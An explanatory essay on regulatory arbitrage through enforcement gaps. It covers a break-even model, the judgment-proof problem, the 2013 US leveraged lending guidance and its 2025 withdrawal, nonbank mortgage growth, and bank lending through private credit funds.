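# Regulatory arbitrage through enforcement gaps, and who gains from it

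## What regulatory arbitrage is and why scale makes it pay

Regulatory arbitrage is the practice of arranging an activity to fall under less costly rules or a weaker enforcer without changing its substance. For example, a company might register its parent in a low-tax country while continuing to operate where it always has. The term came into wider use in writing on financial regulation in the 1980s, according to Murray (2025), in *White shoes in gray areas*, and lawyers now use it about tax, employment, privacy, copyright and artificial intelligence. Its meaning has become less clear as its use has spread. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, finds little agreement on what the term covers and objects to applying it to every kind of legal avoidance, because that makes all regulation look futile.

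The legal scholar Victor Fleischer described regulatory arbitrage as exploiting "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment" in an abstract posted on TaxProf Blog (*Fleischer: Regulatory Arbitrage*, 2010). The parties restructure the deal to cut regulatory costs while leaving its economics largely unchanged. Fleischer also agreed with the popular suspicion that the rich, the well-advised and the politically connected use the practice to escape burdens that other people carry.

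Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, finds that several rival definitions all involve someone deliberately designing an activity to get a particular legal treatment. Following the legal scholar Annelise Riles, she separates two forms. Jurisdictional arbitrage uses differences between places. For example, when the founders of Kazaa, a file-sharing program, faced litigation in the Netherlands, they sold the program to a company in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. Categorical arbitrage uses differences between legal labels, often within one country. The internet radio company Pandora bought an ordinary broadcast station to count as a mixed business and pay lower royalties.

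### Compliance, evasion and the ground between

Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, calls arbitrage in many ways the flip side of compliance, because in both cases a firm weighs the cost of a rule against what it expects to pay for escaping it. Evasion is breaking a rule in the hope that nobody notices. "Avoision", a word Pollman takes from the legal theorist Leo Katz, is conduct that falls between lawful avoidance and evasion and whose legality is hard to call. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, count conduct as avoision if it keeps to the letter of the law, defeats the law's intent and is profitable. In one of their examples, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create plants with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition.

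Firms lobby to change the text of a rule, whereas arbitrage works within the existing text. A firm can do both at once. Uber classed its drivers as contractors, for which it had at least a credible argument under existing employment law, and Pollman counts that as arbitrage. But taxi rules in most places prohibited its service, so Uber also tried to change them, a strategy Pollman calls regulatory entrepreneurship. Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises, is a condition of the regulator, not a move by a firm. Capture can widen a gap in enforcement, but an honest agency with too few inspectors will also leave gaps.

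Fleischer called regulatory arbitrage a "perfectly legal" planning technique, but Partnoy disputes this. People who do these deals differ in how lawful they think the deals are, and a firm may expect to profit from a legally doubtful deal only because the case is unlikely to reach a judge. The objection is strongest where the gap lies in enforcement. If a covered firm, meaning one that the stricter rule binds and the regulator actually checks, buys from a supplier that ignores the rule, the supplier is evading the law but the buyer may not have broken any law.

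### Four kinds of gap

Legislators sometimes write different rules for different kinds of firm. Banks take insured deposits and answer to bank supervisors, but a nonbank lender can make much the same loan outside most bank regulation. This difference has been central to recent changes in risky corporate lending and mortgage lending in the United States.

A size threshold applies a rule only above a certain level of assets, revenue or, in some AI laws, training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model. Smaller US banks are exempt from a cap on debit-card fees, for example, and state laws on the most advanced AI models start at a set amount of compute. A large firm cannot easily shrink below a threshold, but it can contract with a smaller firm that is already below it. Legislators can count a firm's affiliates, the companies under common control with it, but contract partners are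 usually not counted. ICLE's *Todd Zywicki on Financial Regulation and Arbitrary Risk Thresholds* summarises the law professor's argument that size triggers in US banking law encourage arbitrage and mergers and raise costs for consumers. ICLE, a market-oriented think tank, also published Zywicki's paper.

Exemptions by purpose excuse an activity because of what it is for, usually research. Yew and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's example of Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from international whaling rules. Research exemptions also matter for AI, both in gathering training data and under the EU's AI Act.

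The last kind of gap arises when the same rules apply to everyone but are enforced unevenly. Many national authorities enforce Europe's privacy regulation, and where a company puts its headquarters helps decide which of them takes the lead. Uneven enforcement can also arise within one country. Partnoy lists the reasons why the expected penalty for a violation is less than the harm it does: regulators fail to detect violations, lack the money to bring every case they could, and run into procedural obstacles in the cases they do bring. A small and obscure partner benefits from all of these. Anyone can find a threshold or an exemption by reading the statute, but a habit of not inspecting certain firms is harder to see and much harder to prove afterwards.

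### The break-even sum

Take a covered firm that pays *k* per unit to comply with some rule. The unit might be a loan, a card payment or a batch of training data. A partner that ignores the rule saves the cost of complying but runs a risk: with probability *p* a regulator penalises it by an amount *F* per unit, so it expects to lose *p* × *F*. It charges the covered firm for that risk and adds a margin *m*. The covered firm therefore saves *k* − *pF* − *m* on every unit it hands over. Against the saving stands a fixed cost *S* for lawyers, contracts and restructuring, which does not depend on volume. Moving *q* units gains the firm

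*q*(*k* − *pF* − *m*) − *S*

Suppose compliance costs $10 a unit. The partner faces a 5% chance of an $80 penalty on each unit, so it expects to lose $4. It charges the covered firm $7 to cover that loss and earn a $3 margin, which saves the firm $3 a unit. If the arrangement has a fixed cost of $3 million, the firm breaks even at 1 million units. A firm with 10 million units gains $27 million. A firm with 500,000 units would lose $1.5 million, so it does better to comply, although it faces the same rule, regulator and partner.

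The basic reason scale helps is that a large firm can spread the legal bill over more units, even if it is no cleverer or less scrupulous than a small one. Palan (2025), introducing a book on how multinationals exploit differences between legal systems, writes that real schemes cost a great deal to set up and vet, and that larger and wealthier groups can more easily justify the expense.

Ordinary arbitrage eliminates its own profits, because traders buy where a thing is cheap and sell where it is expensive until the two prices meet. Partnoy argues that regulatory arbitrage has no such end point. In one of his examples, capital rules add $1 to the cost of holding a $100 share, but only 50 cents to the cost of holding a derivative that gives the same economic position. Trading cannot remove this difference because it comes from the rule, so it lasts until someone changes the rule.

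Even if the difference lasts, the covered firm may not keep it. In the example, the two sides have $6 a unit to divide, which is the $10 compliance cost less the $4 expected penalty. At 10 million units, the partner's $3 margin comes to $30 million, more than the large firm's own $27 million. If only one partner can do the work, it can push its margin towards $6 and leave the covered firm with almost nothing. If dozens can, competition drives the margin down. Customers may also get a share where the covered firms compete on price. Scale determines which firms can profit from the arrangement, but the division of the gain depends on bargaining power, which the formula takes as given.

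The result also depends on enforcement. If the chance of a penalty rises from 5% to 8.75%, the saving vanishes at any volume. If the law-breaking partner is replaced with one that is lawfully exempt, the expected penalty drops to zero and the saving becomes $7 a unit. Break-even then falls to about 430,000 units, and even the small firm gains $500,000. A wide enough gap makes the fixed cost unimportant and removes much of the large firm's advantage.

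Banking offers a test of this. *Why Don't All Banks Practice Regulatory Arbitrage?* (Boyson, Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2015) compares two ways US banks got around capital requirements, the rules on how much of a bank's funding must be able to absorb losses. Fixed costs mattered in the same way here, although neither scheme involved handing work to a partner. In one, banks moved assets into separate vehicles that funded themselves with short-term debt. Fixed costs were high, and only the very largest banks could use the scheme, but almost all of them did.

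The other scheme was cheap. A bank's parent company set up a trust, the trust sold "trust preferred securities" to investors, and the parent borrowed the proceeds. From October 1996 the Federal Reserve let parents count these securities towards their core capital, up to a limit, even though the parent could deduct the interest for tax purposes, as it would on any debt. Nearly every bank could do this, yet hundreds of the 857 in the sample never did. Whether a bank used the securities depended mainly on whether capital rules were keeping it from taking risks it wanted to take, rather than on its size. When Boyson and colleagues dropped banks with more than $50 billion in assets, the same characteristics still predicted which banks used the securities. In the formula, *k* therefore differs between banks. A bank that would hold plenty of capital anyway pays almost nothing to comply, so it would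 save almost nothing by using the scheme.

### What holds firms back

Executives tend to mention reputation as the limit on regulatory arbitrage, but its effect is hard to quantify. Pollman writes of a "social licence", the public acceptance a business needs to keep operating, and her main example is Uber. In 2017 London's transport authority refused to renew the company's licence, partly because of Greyball, software that Uber had used in other cities to show suspected officials a fake version of its app. Uber won the licence back on appeal the next year, for a shorter term than usual and after promising changes. The case is limited evidence that reputation restrains arbitrage, because London was responding to a tool for dodging inspectors and to public safety concerns, not to the way Uber classed its drivers. Pollman also notes that the public has to see an arbitrage before it can object,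 and that companies selling to consumers have more to fear than those selling to other businesses. Arbitrage through a contract with an obscure supplier is especially hard for the public to see. Reputational damage probably hurts large, well-known firms most, which offsets some of the advantage of scale.

Making the firm that ordered the work liable for it limits arbitrage more firmly. Suppose that in the example a court or regulator could also penalise the covered firm by $80 a unit, with the same 5% chance. That adds $4 to the expected cost per unit, turning the $3 saving into a $1 loss, so the deal loses money at any volume. Much therefore depends on whether the law treats the partner as independent or as part of the firm that hired it.

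A firm that hands over a task also hands over the daily decisions about how to do it, and its partner may cut corners on quality as well as on regulation. According to Pollman, Fleischer counts the cost of monitoring the other side among the transaction costs that restrain arbitrage. If inspection costs $1 a unit, it takes up a third of the saving in the example. A firm that directs its partner's work in detail will also find it harder to argue that the partner acted alone.

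Fleischer gave less weight to professional and ethical scruples. Lawyers worry about their reputations, but he considered this concern "almost trivial" in practice, given how common arbitrage is.

### Partners too poor to pay

We have assumed so far that the partner can pay its penalty, but often it could not. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when a party can cause more harm than it can pay for. Someone with assets of $30,000 who causes $100,000 of damage treats the accident as a $30,000 loss, since that is all a court can collect. Such a party has too little reason to stay out of dangerous activities. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions in damage. A party in this position also has too little reason to be careful once it has started.

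As an example of the second effect, some extra effort, which the party making it values at $4,000, would cut the chance of a $100,000 accident from 10% to 5%. The effort is worth making because it prevents $5,000 of expected harm. Under strict liability, where whoever causes the accident pays, a party with $30,000 saves itself only $1,500 by making the effort, so it will not bother. It would need more than $80,000 to gain from taking care. Under a negligence rule, a party that took proper care owes nothing, so the same effort removes the whole expected bill instead of half of it, and anything above $40,000 is enough. Shavell proves that, in general, negligence leads people to take proper care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does, but the poorest stay careless under both.

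A partner's limited funds change the break-even calculation. A penalty of $80 on each of 10 million units comes to $800 million. A partner worth $100 million can lose at most $10 a unit, so its expected loss is 50 cents a unit instead of $4. If it passes the difference on, the large firm's gain rises from $27 million to $62 million. The small firm's gain doesn't change, because the penalty on 500,000 units would be $40 million, which the partner could pay. Thinly funded partners therefore give high-volume firms an advantage unrelated to legal fees.

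Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish the judgment-proof problem from that of the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody brings to court. The distinction matters in practice because a disappearing defendant means a low *p*, which more inspectors can raise, whereas a judgment-proof one means a ceiling on *F*. With the ceiling at $10 a unit, a regulator would have to penalise the partner 70% of the time to cancel the saving, compared with 8.75% for a partner who could pay the full fine.

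Shavell found a drawback in each possible remedy. Parties with few assets seldom choose to buy liability insurance because much of the premium covers losses that victims would otherwise bear. For someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 claim, that share is 70%. Compulsory insurance improves care if insurers can observe it and tie premiums to it, but can make care worse if they cannot, a result that Shavell (2005) revisits in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. Minimum asset requirements shut out some parties who ought to be in business. A chemical plant might be capable of several million dollars of damage but, because accidents are rare, do only about $100,000 of expected harm. An operator willing to pay that $100,000 would fail a $2 million asset requirement. Extending liability to a richer party works to the extent that that party can control the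 poorer one's conduct. Direct safety regulation also helps, but another rule will not do much where the problem began with a partner that nobody inspects, since that partner can ignore it.

### When arbitrage does some good

Compliance is not always worth its cost, though the discussion so far has assumed it is. Partnoy gives the example of exchange-traded funds, which developed alongside mutual funds partly because mutual-fund rules, such as pricing at the end of each day, were costly. If those rules were inefficient, exchange-traded funds gave investors relief from them. Pollman cites the legal scholar Kristelia García's related argument that arbitrage can prompt innovation and alert Congress to a law that treats similar firms differently for no good reason. Erin O'Hara and Larry Ribstein, whom Beylin (2020) quotes, went further, arguing that when firms can choose their legal regime, the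 law may become more efficient because bad regimes end up governing fewer and fewer people.

Firms also leave good regimes, which weakens the O'Hara and Ribstein argument. A rule that protects outsiders, such as depositors or the neighbours of a chemical plant, costs the firm money, so the firm has the same reason to escape it whether or not the rule is worth having. A firm's departure is therefore poor evidence that a rule is bad. Cauble (2017), in *Exploiting Regulatory Inconsistencies*, defends the narrower claim that a mismatch between two sets of rules is not in itself a problem. An instrument such as a trust preferred security may count as debt for tax and as equity for bank capital. The two regimes can have good reasons to classify it differently, so using both labels need not defeat the purpose of either.

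Arbitrage can also look like ordinary specialisation. A partner that does one task for twenty clients may do it better and more cheaply than any of them, and may also comply more cheaply. One test is whether the deal would still be profitable if the partner followed all the covered firm's rules. Once inspectors arrive, the saving was probably regulatory if the work comes back in-house or moves to another unchecked supplier, whereas if it stays, the partner was probably good at it.

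Tax courts face a version of this problem when they have to separate transactions with a real business purpose from those that companies carry out mainly for the tax treatment. Borek, Frattarelli and Hart (2014) apply the economic theory of the firm to this problem in *Tax Shelters or Efficient Tax Planning?*. As the blog post *the theory of firm and tax* (2013) explains, the theory focuses on residual control rights, roughly the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A restructuring has substance if those rights really pass to an independent party, but it looks more like a change on paper if the original firm still makes the decisions.

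The effects on other people are better evidence, because little should go wrong when activity escapes a useless rule. Boyson and colleagues found that banks with more trust preferred securities in their capital were closer to default, earned less during the 2008 crisis, and were more likely to need government capital. That counts against the idea that capital rules were a pointless burden. It does not show that the securities themselves did the damage, since the banks that issued them already wanted more risk. There is much less evidence on AI rules. Yew and colleagues (2025) found little documented avoision of the EU's AI Act and relied on precedents from other fields. Finance has older rules and better data, including cases in which regulators tightened enforcement on banks but not on their competitors.

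## The 2013 US guidance on risky corporate loans

One such case concerns leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already owe a lot relative to what they earn. Companies often use them to pay for a buyout or an acquisition. Most exceed $50 million, and few lenders want to hold one alone, so an arranger, traditionally a bank, negotiates the terms and divides the loan among a group of lenders called a syndicate.

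Lenders compare a borrower's debt with its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation), a rough measure of the cash it has for paying creditors. At 8% interest, a company with an EBITDA of $50 million and debt of $300 million, or six times EBITDA, pays $24 million in interest in the first year. If it must also repay half the debt over seven years, it pays about $21 million more a year, leaving less than $5 million for taxes and new equipment. With debt at seven times EBITDA, interest and repayment would total $53 million in the first year, more than its EBITDA.

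### What the regulators asked of banks

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) share the supervision of US banks. In March 2013 they jointly issued the *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*, which told banks how to manage risky corporate loans and replaced a text from 2001. Since 2001, the agencies had seen rapid growth in risky credit and weaker protections for lenders. Some banks had also been left holding large commitments when buyers became less willing to take risks.

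The guidance had no numeric limits. Debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries", but a bank could still make such a loan. The guidance also had no fixed definition of a leveraged loan, so each bank had to write its own, drawing on common markers such as total debt above four times EBITDA. Examiners commonly treated a borrower's ability to repay at least half its total debt in five to seven years as evidence of adequate repayment capacity.

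The agencies did not adopt the guidance as a rule and attached no penalty to it. It had force because bank examiners could count poor controls at a bank with a large leveraged-loan business toward the serious finding of "unsafe-and-unsound" practices.

Some commenters on the draft wanted an exemption for banks below a certain size. The agencies refused, although they expected less elaborate controls from a bank that made only a few simple loans. The guidance also covered a bank's subsidiaries and affiliates, so a bank could not avoid it by moving the business to another company in its group. But it did not cover unaffiliated nonbanks, such as hedge funds and private equity funds. A borrower that a bank turned away could go to one of them for the same loan.

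The paperwork took little work for firms of this size. The OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC estimated that a national bank in this market would spend about 1,700 hours a year on it, less than one full-time employee's work. The larger cost of complying, *k* in the break-even calculation, was the lost profit on loans the bank could no longer make.

### The clarifications of November 2014

On 7 November 2014 the agencies published answers to 26 questions about the guidance. According to a law-firm note on Mondaq, they released the answers with that year's review of large loans shared between banks, which had a supplement on leveraged loans. The firm also observed that funds not covered by the guidance were already doing many of the deals.

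The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Frequently Asked Questions for Implementing March 2013 Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2014) repeated that six times EBITDA was not a "bright line", though loans above it might receive extra scrutiny. Other answers were stricter. Examiners grade loans "pass" or one of several worse grades, starting with "special mention". The agencies now said that a leveraged loan graded below pass when the bank made it was inconsistent with safe lending, unless it was part of an effort to rescue an existing bad loan. They added that they had already criticised banks for making such loans.

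Several answers dealt with possible ways around the guidance. A bank could not leave a loan out of its definition merely because the money was not for a buyout. It had to apply the same standards to loans it meant to sell in full, and a US bank could not avoid them by booking a loan abroad. The agencies warned that they would "closely scrutinize attempts to bypass supervisory expectations".

Banks could still take on some of the same risk in other ways. A trading desk could buy and sell existing loans graded below pass. A bank that only invested in collateralised loan obligations, which are securities backed by pools of leveraged loans, did not have to apply the guidance to them. The agencies also did not forbid banks from lending to funds that held leveraged loans, but banks had to measure and report that lending as indirect exposure.

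### How lenders responded

*Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk* (Kim, Plosser and Santos, 2018) first appeared in 2017 as a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It uses data on syndicated loans to compare the market shares of the most closely supervised banks (which were also among the largest), other banks, and nonbanks. It covers three periods: before the guidance, between the guidance and the clarifications, and after the clarifications. Market shares help because a general fall in demand for risky loans would shrink everybody's lending without necessarily changing each group's share. But a bank can lose market share while lending as much as before, if its rivals grow.

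For more than a year and a half after regulators issued the guidance in March 2013, banks generally kept up their leveraged lending. After regulators clarified it, the large, closely supervised banks cut back, while nonbanks not affiliated with regulated banks lent more. The guidance had much less effect on other banks.

Kim and colleagues also followed individual borrowers from one loan to the next to see whether they changed lenders. Market shares alone cannot show this, because the big banks' old customers might have stopped borrowing while nonbanks found new ones. After the clarifications, borrowers moved from the closely supervised banks to nonbanks, which supports the paper's description of the change as a migration.

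The timing suggests that enforcement mattered more than the wording of the guidance. The 2013 guidance stayed in place throughout, but the big banks cut back only after the agencies explained how examiners would apply it. The study cannot separate the effect of the 26 answers from that of the loan review published on the same day. Another change that affected only the largest banks in late 2014 could also have caused some of the pattern.

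The response of the other banks is harder to interpret. The agencies said in 2014 that every regulated lender faced the same standard, so in principle the smaller banks should have cut back too. Examiners may have pressed them less. The smaller banks may also have had few leveraged loans to cut, since the agencies had observed that very large institutions held most of them.

### Bank money behind nonbank loans

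Kim and colleagues also found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, "possibly to finance their growing leveraged lending". The caution is justified because a nonbank could use borrowed money to make new loans to companies, refinance old debts or buy something else. Nonbanks' borrowing and lending rose over the same period, as we would expect if the borrowing paid for the lending, but this doesn't show that money from a particular bank loan reached a particular company.

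If the money did go into these loans, some of the risk that had left the banks came back to them in another form. Suppose a bank would once have lent $100 million to a heavily indebted company. A fund now makes the loan, using $40 million of its investors' money and $60 million borrowed from the bank. If the company repays only $70 million, the investors lose $30 million and the bank loses nothing. If it repays only $50 million, the investors lose all $40 million and the bank loses $10 million, assuming the fund has no other assets. The bank is safer than if it had made the loan itself, but a deep recession could still hurt it. Capital rules can also make a loan to a fund cheaper for the bank to hold than a direct loan to the company.

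This is why Kim and colleagues refer to a "revolving door of risk". They conclude that the guidance reduced banks' leveraged lending, but they are less sure that it reduced the danger to the financial system. To settle that, we would need to know how much the funds borrowed against these loans and how much of their investors' money would be lost before the banks lost any.

### Whether nonbank loans were riskier

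The migration would matter more if nonbanks were careless lenders. Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks used laxer lending policies than banks. *Non-bank lending and firm performance* (Biswas, Ozkan and Yin, 2025) is less reassuring, although it covers what happened to borrowers after the loan rather than lenders' standards for making it.

Biswas and colleagues used data on US syndicated loans from 1997 to 2016 to compare companies that borrowed through a nonbank arranger with those that borrowed through a bank. Nonbanks tend to attract riskier and less profitable borrowers, so the researchers weighted the companies to make the two groups match on characteristics such as past performance. In the three years after the loan, the nonbank borrowers' EBITDA was on average 1.1% lower per year. These borrowers also had more volatile share prices and earnings, grew faster and spent more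 on acquisitions.

The proposed explanation is that banks monitor their borrowers more closely. In this sample, nonbank loans ran longer and were less likely to include financial covenants, which are promises to keep measures such as debt within agreed limits. A borrower that breaks a covenant usually has to renegotiate with its lender, so covenants give the lender regular chances to intervene. Profitability fell more at companies that borrowed only from nonbanks in a given year than at those that also had a bank-arranged loan. This fits the explanation, though companies that still have access to a bank may be healthier in ways the data do not capture.

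To deal with such hidden differences, Biswas and colleagues used the November 2014 clarifications as a natural experiment. They compared borrowers in states with strict and lenient bank regulators, expecting the clarifications to have more effect where regulators were strict. In the strict states, banks cut their leveraged lending, nonbanks did not, and borrowers became more likely to use a nonbank. Those borrowers then became less profitable and took more risk than borrowers in the lenient states.

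This is better evidence than the simple comparison, but it does not isolate the effect of monitoring. Some companies in the strict states may have found no lender, as the paper acknowledges, and a lack of credit alone can reduce a company's profits. State strictness is also an indirect measure of pressure from a federal policy that mainly affected the largest banks, many of which lend across the country.

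Biswas and colleagues discuss a 2022 study in which Chernenko and colleagues reached a different result for medium-sized public companies between 2010 and 2015. Nonbanks again used fewer covenants, but they more often took warrants, which are rights to buy shares that let the lender profit if the borrower does well. After adjusting for the borrowers' characteristics, Chernenko and colleagues found that nonbank and bank customers performed about equally well. Biswas and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their own sample is mainly large public companies.

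Together, the studies give some reason to think that large companies did worse after borrowing from nonbanks, but they do not establish that nonbanks made bad loans. A less profitable borrower can still repay in full, and a lender that expects more trouble can charge a higher interest rate. Biswas and colleagues found that nonbanks did charge higher rates.

### Who gained and who lost

The largest banks lost direct business when customers took their loans to competitors, which then earned the interest and arrangement fees. In the break-even example, by contrast, the covered firm chose to hand work to a partner and kept part of the saving. A bank could earn back some of the lost income by lending to a competing fund, but the fund would keep the difference between what the company paid it and what it paid the bank.

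This complicates the claim that powerful firms always gain from uneven enforcement. The big banks had the lawyers and the loan volume to profit from restructuring around the guidance, but it also covered their affiliates, so they could not simply move the business within the group. Regulators also supervised them most closely because of their size.

The funds that took over the lending gained most clearly. They were more lightly regulated than banks but not necessarily weak or poor, since they included hedge funds and private equity funds. Companies that wanted more debt than banks would now provide also gained, since they could still borrow it, though often at a higher price. It is unclear from the evidence whether the public gained from safer banks, because banks lent to the funds.

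### The withdrawal in 2025

Hill (2025), in *OCC, FDIC Scrap Obama-Era Leveraged Lending Guidance*, reported that banks also criticized the guidance itself, arguing that it made it harder for them to compete with nonbanks. On 5 December 2025 the OCC and FDIC, two of the three agencies, withdrew it along with the 2014 clarifications. The OCC and FDIC (2025) called both texts "overly restrictive" and blamed them for a significant shift of leveraged lending from banks to nonbanks, which bank regulators don't oversee. They also objected that the guidance had covered loans it was never meant to, including some to companies with good credit ratings.

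The agencies' remaining reason was procedural. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had found that the guidance counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, so the agencies should have submitted it to Congress but never did. According to Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025), critics complained that examiners kept enforcing the guidance after that finding.

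The OCC and FDIC replaced the guidance with eight general principles. Banks still have to define leveraged loans for themselves, set a limit on the risk they will take and consider whether a borrower can reduce its debt over a reasonable period. Examiners still review the grades banks give their loans. The agencies dropped the markers of four and six times EBITDA and the test of repaying half the debt in five to seven years.

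Kim and colleagues' results support the agencies' claim that the guidance moved lending to nonbanks, at least after November 2014. But banks' share of corporate lending was already falling well before 2013, so the guidance cannot explain all of the decline. Biswas and colleagues trace the harm to regulating banks without regulating nonbanks at the same time. A government could close that gap either by loosening the rules for banks or by supervising nonbanks.

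The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal and declined to comment, Banking Dive reported. Its own letter containing the guidance was still on its website in July 2026. The letter is addressed to bank holding companies and to the state banks that the Federal Reserve supervises, so a national bank could be free of the guidance while its parent company was not. Mayer Brown doubts that the Federal Reserve's version has any legal effect. If examiners still apply it, the withdrawal has opened a new gap between banks with different regulators.

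If the guidance was the main thing keeping banks out of this market, its withdrawal should bring lending back to them. In February 2026, Ocejo (2026), in *What the Rescission of the 2013 Leveraged Lending Guidance Means*, called the withdrawal "potentially significant" for banks and borrowers, but there is little evidence so far that lending is returning. If it never returns, that would not prove the guidance harmless, because funds have had more than a decade to build relationships with borrowers and may keep those borrowers without any regulatory advantage.

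More recent evidence concerns bank lending to private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. A Federal Reserve Bank of Boston report found that this lending had grown over the past decade, according to *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026). By October 2026 the Federal Reserve was examining how Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks valued their private-credit loans, according to *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (Dimauro, 2026). It was also asking about the banks' total exposure and the quality of the collateral.

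## Mortgage lenders and private credit funds

Stricter regulation is only one possible reason US banks have lost business to nonbanks. Nonbanks might also have had better technology, or served customers that banks never wanted. The most detailed attempt to separate these causes, *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2017, revised 2018), covers US home mortgages from 2007 to 2015. It attributes about 60% of nonbanks' growth to regulation and about 30% to technology.

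Nonbanks made about 30% of new US mortgages in 2007 and 50% in 2015. Their share grew from about 45% to 75% among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that helps less creditworthy buyers. Online lenders such as Quicken Loans, which handle nearly the whole application without a loan officer, grew from about 3% to 12% of all mortgages. Part of the growth may have been a recovery, since nonbanks had roughly 30% of the market among the largest lenders before the financial crisis, but many collapsed when investors stopped buying securities backed by risky mortgages in 2007.

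### Four shocks to mortgage banks

Buchak and colleagues examined four changes that made mortgage lending harder for banks:

- **Capital.** After the crisis banks had to build up capital, which left them less room to hold mortgages.
- **Servicing rights.** A lender that sells a mortgage often keeps the right to collect the borrower's payments for a fee. In 2013 the Federal Reserve finalised a rule that made these rights more expensive for banks to hold.
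- **Lawsuits.** Lenders paid large settlements over their conduct before and during the crisis, and 98% of the lawsuits in the data targeted banks.
- **A stricter supervisor.** In 2011 the government closed the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which had a reputation for leniency, and divided its work among other agencies. Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, had earlier switched from the OCC to the OTS, a move that critics saw as a sign of regulators competing to be lax.

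These changes affected some counties more than others because different banks dominated different counties. Buchak and colleagues measured a county's exposure to the capital increase, for example, by weighting the rise in each bank's capital ratio by the bank's share of the county's mortgage lending in 2008. If a bank with 60% of the lending raised its ratio by 10 points and a bank with the other 40% raised its ratio by 5, the county's exposure would be 8.

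On all four measures, nonbanks gained more market share in the more exposed counties. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with an extra gain of 3.4 percentage points for the capital increase, 2.0 for lawsuits, 1.9 for servicing rights and 1.2 for the closure of the OTS. The average gain was about 20 points. Nonbanks also lent more in these counties, so their share did not rise only because banks lent less. The timing also fits, since nonbanks' share jumped in 2011 in the counties where OTS-supervised lenders had been most active, and in 2013 in those where banks relied most on servicing rights.

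The capital result is the hardest to interpret because a bank's capital ratio rises when it cuts lending for any reason. Buchak and colleagues therefore used the capital that banks lost between 2006 and 2008 to predict how much they would later rebuild, and found the same pattern. But banks that had lost capital might have rebuilt it without any new rule, so this test links the shift more firmly to weakened banks than to regulation. The closure of the OTS, which was the closest to a change of enforcer alone, had the smallest effect on market share.

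### What the 60% figure assumes

County comparisons cannot give a national total, since a rule that affected every county equally would not show up in them. To get one, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which borrowers choose between banks, ordinary nonbanks and online lenders on the basis of interest rates and quality of service. Regulation enters as a limit on how many willing borrowers a bank can serve. If *γ* is the fraction it can serve, with 2008 set at 1, then in any later year

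ln *γ* = *α*(*b* − *n*) + ln *R* + *q*

Here *b* and *n* are the interest rates of a typical bank and a typical ordinary nonbank, *R* is the bank's market share divided by the nonbank's, *α* is how strongly borrowers react to rates, and *q* is the nonbank's quality of service relative to the bank's. The data contain rates and market shares but not quality, so Buchak and colleagues worked out *q* for 2008 and assumed it stayed the same.

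If the two lenders charged the same rate and had equal shares in 2008, *q* is zero. If they still charge the same rate in 2015 but the bank's share is half the nonbank's, *γ* is 0.5. The model attributes the whole change to rules that stop the bank from serving half of its willing borrowers. The same figures would appear if ordinary nonbanks had improved their service, if the crisis had damaged banks' reputations, or if banks had decided for themselves that mortgages were too risky. The 60% is therefore too high if ordinary nonbanks became more attractive for other reasons, and too low if banks did.

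Buchak and colleagues then ran the model with one cause at a time. When regulation tightened but online lenders were no better than in 2008, nonbanks gained about 12 of the roughly 20 points. When online lending improved but regulation didn't tighten, online lenders gained about 8 points and ordinary nonbanks lost about 2, a net gain of 6 for nonbanks. That leaves about 2 points unexplained.

The model's estimated burden grows mainly after 2011, when many of the new rules were being introduced, which gives some support to interpreting it as regulation. But ordinary nonbanks charged only about 0.03 percentage points less than banks for similar loans, or about $60 a year on a $200,000 mortgage. We would expect a bigger discount if low compliance costs had been their main advantage. This is why regulation in the model mostly restricts how much banks lend, whereas in the break-even calculation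 it adds a cost *k* to every unit.

Online lenders charged about 0.13 percentage points more than banks, or $260 a year on the same mortgage, and still gained customers. Buchak and colleagues think borrowers were paying for convenience. Some of the firms that gained were very large, including Quicken, the third-largest US mortgage lender by 2015. But these firms competed with the banks, which had not hired them to escape the rules.

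The nonbanks also had help from another part of the government. They keep almost none of the mortgages they make, so they need buyers. By 2015 they were selling nearly half of their loans to government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, up from 30% in 2007. Without these buyers, lighter regulation would have helped them much less.

### How a bank lends through a fund

Banks play a larger part in nonbank corporate lending. Private credit funds often lend to medium-sized companies owned by private equity firms, and much of what the funds borrow comes from banks. Capital rules make lending to the funds attractive to banks. Regulators assign each loan a risk weight, the percentage of its value used to calculate the bank's required capital. A loan to a medium-sized company usually has a weight of 100%, while a loan to a fund can have one of 20%.

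To get the lower weight, the fund places its loans in a separate company that it owns, and the bank lends to that company. The bank typically lends $65 for every $100 of the fund's loans, so its own loan is "overcollateralised", or backed by assets worth more than the debt. The rules treat the bank as holding the safest slice of a securitisation, a pool of loans divided into layers of risk.

Suppose a bank must hold capital equal to 10% of its risk-weighted loans. If it lends $100 directly to a company, the full $100 counts, so the bank needs $10 of capital. If a fund makes the loan and the bank supplies $65 of the money, only 20% of that, or $13, counts, so the bank needs $1.30.

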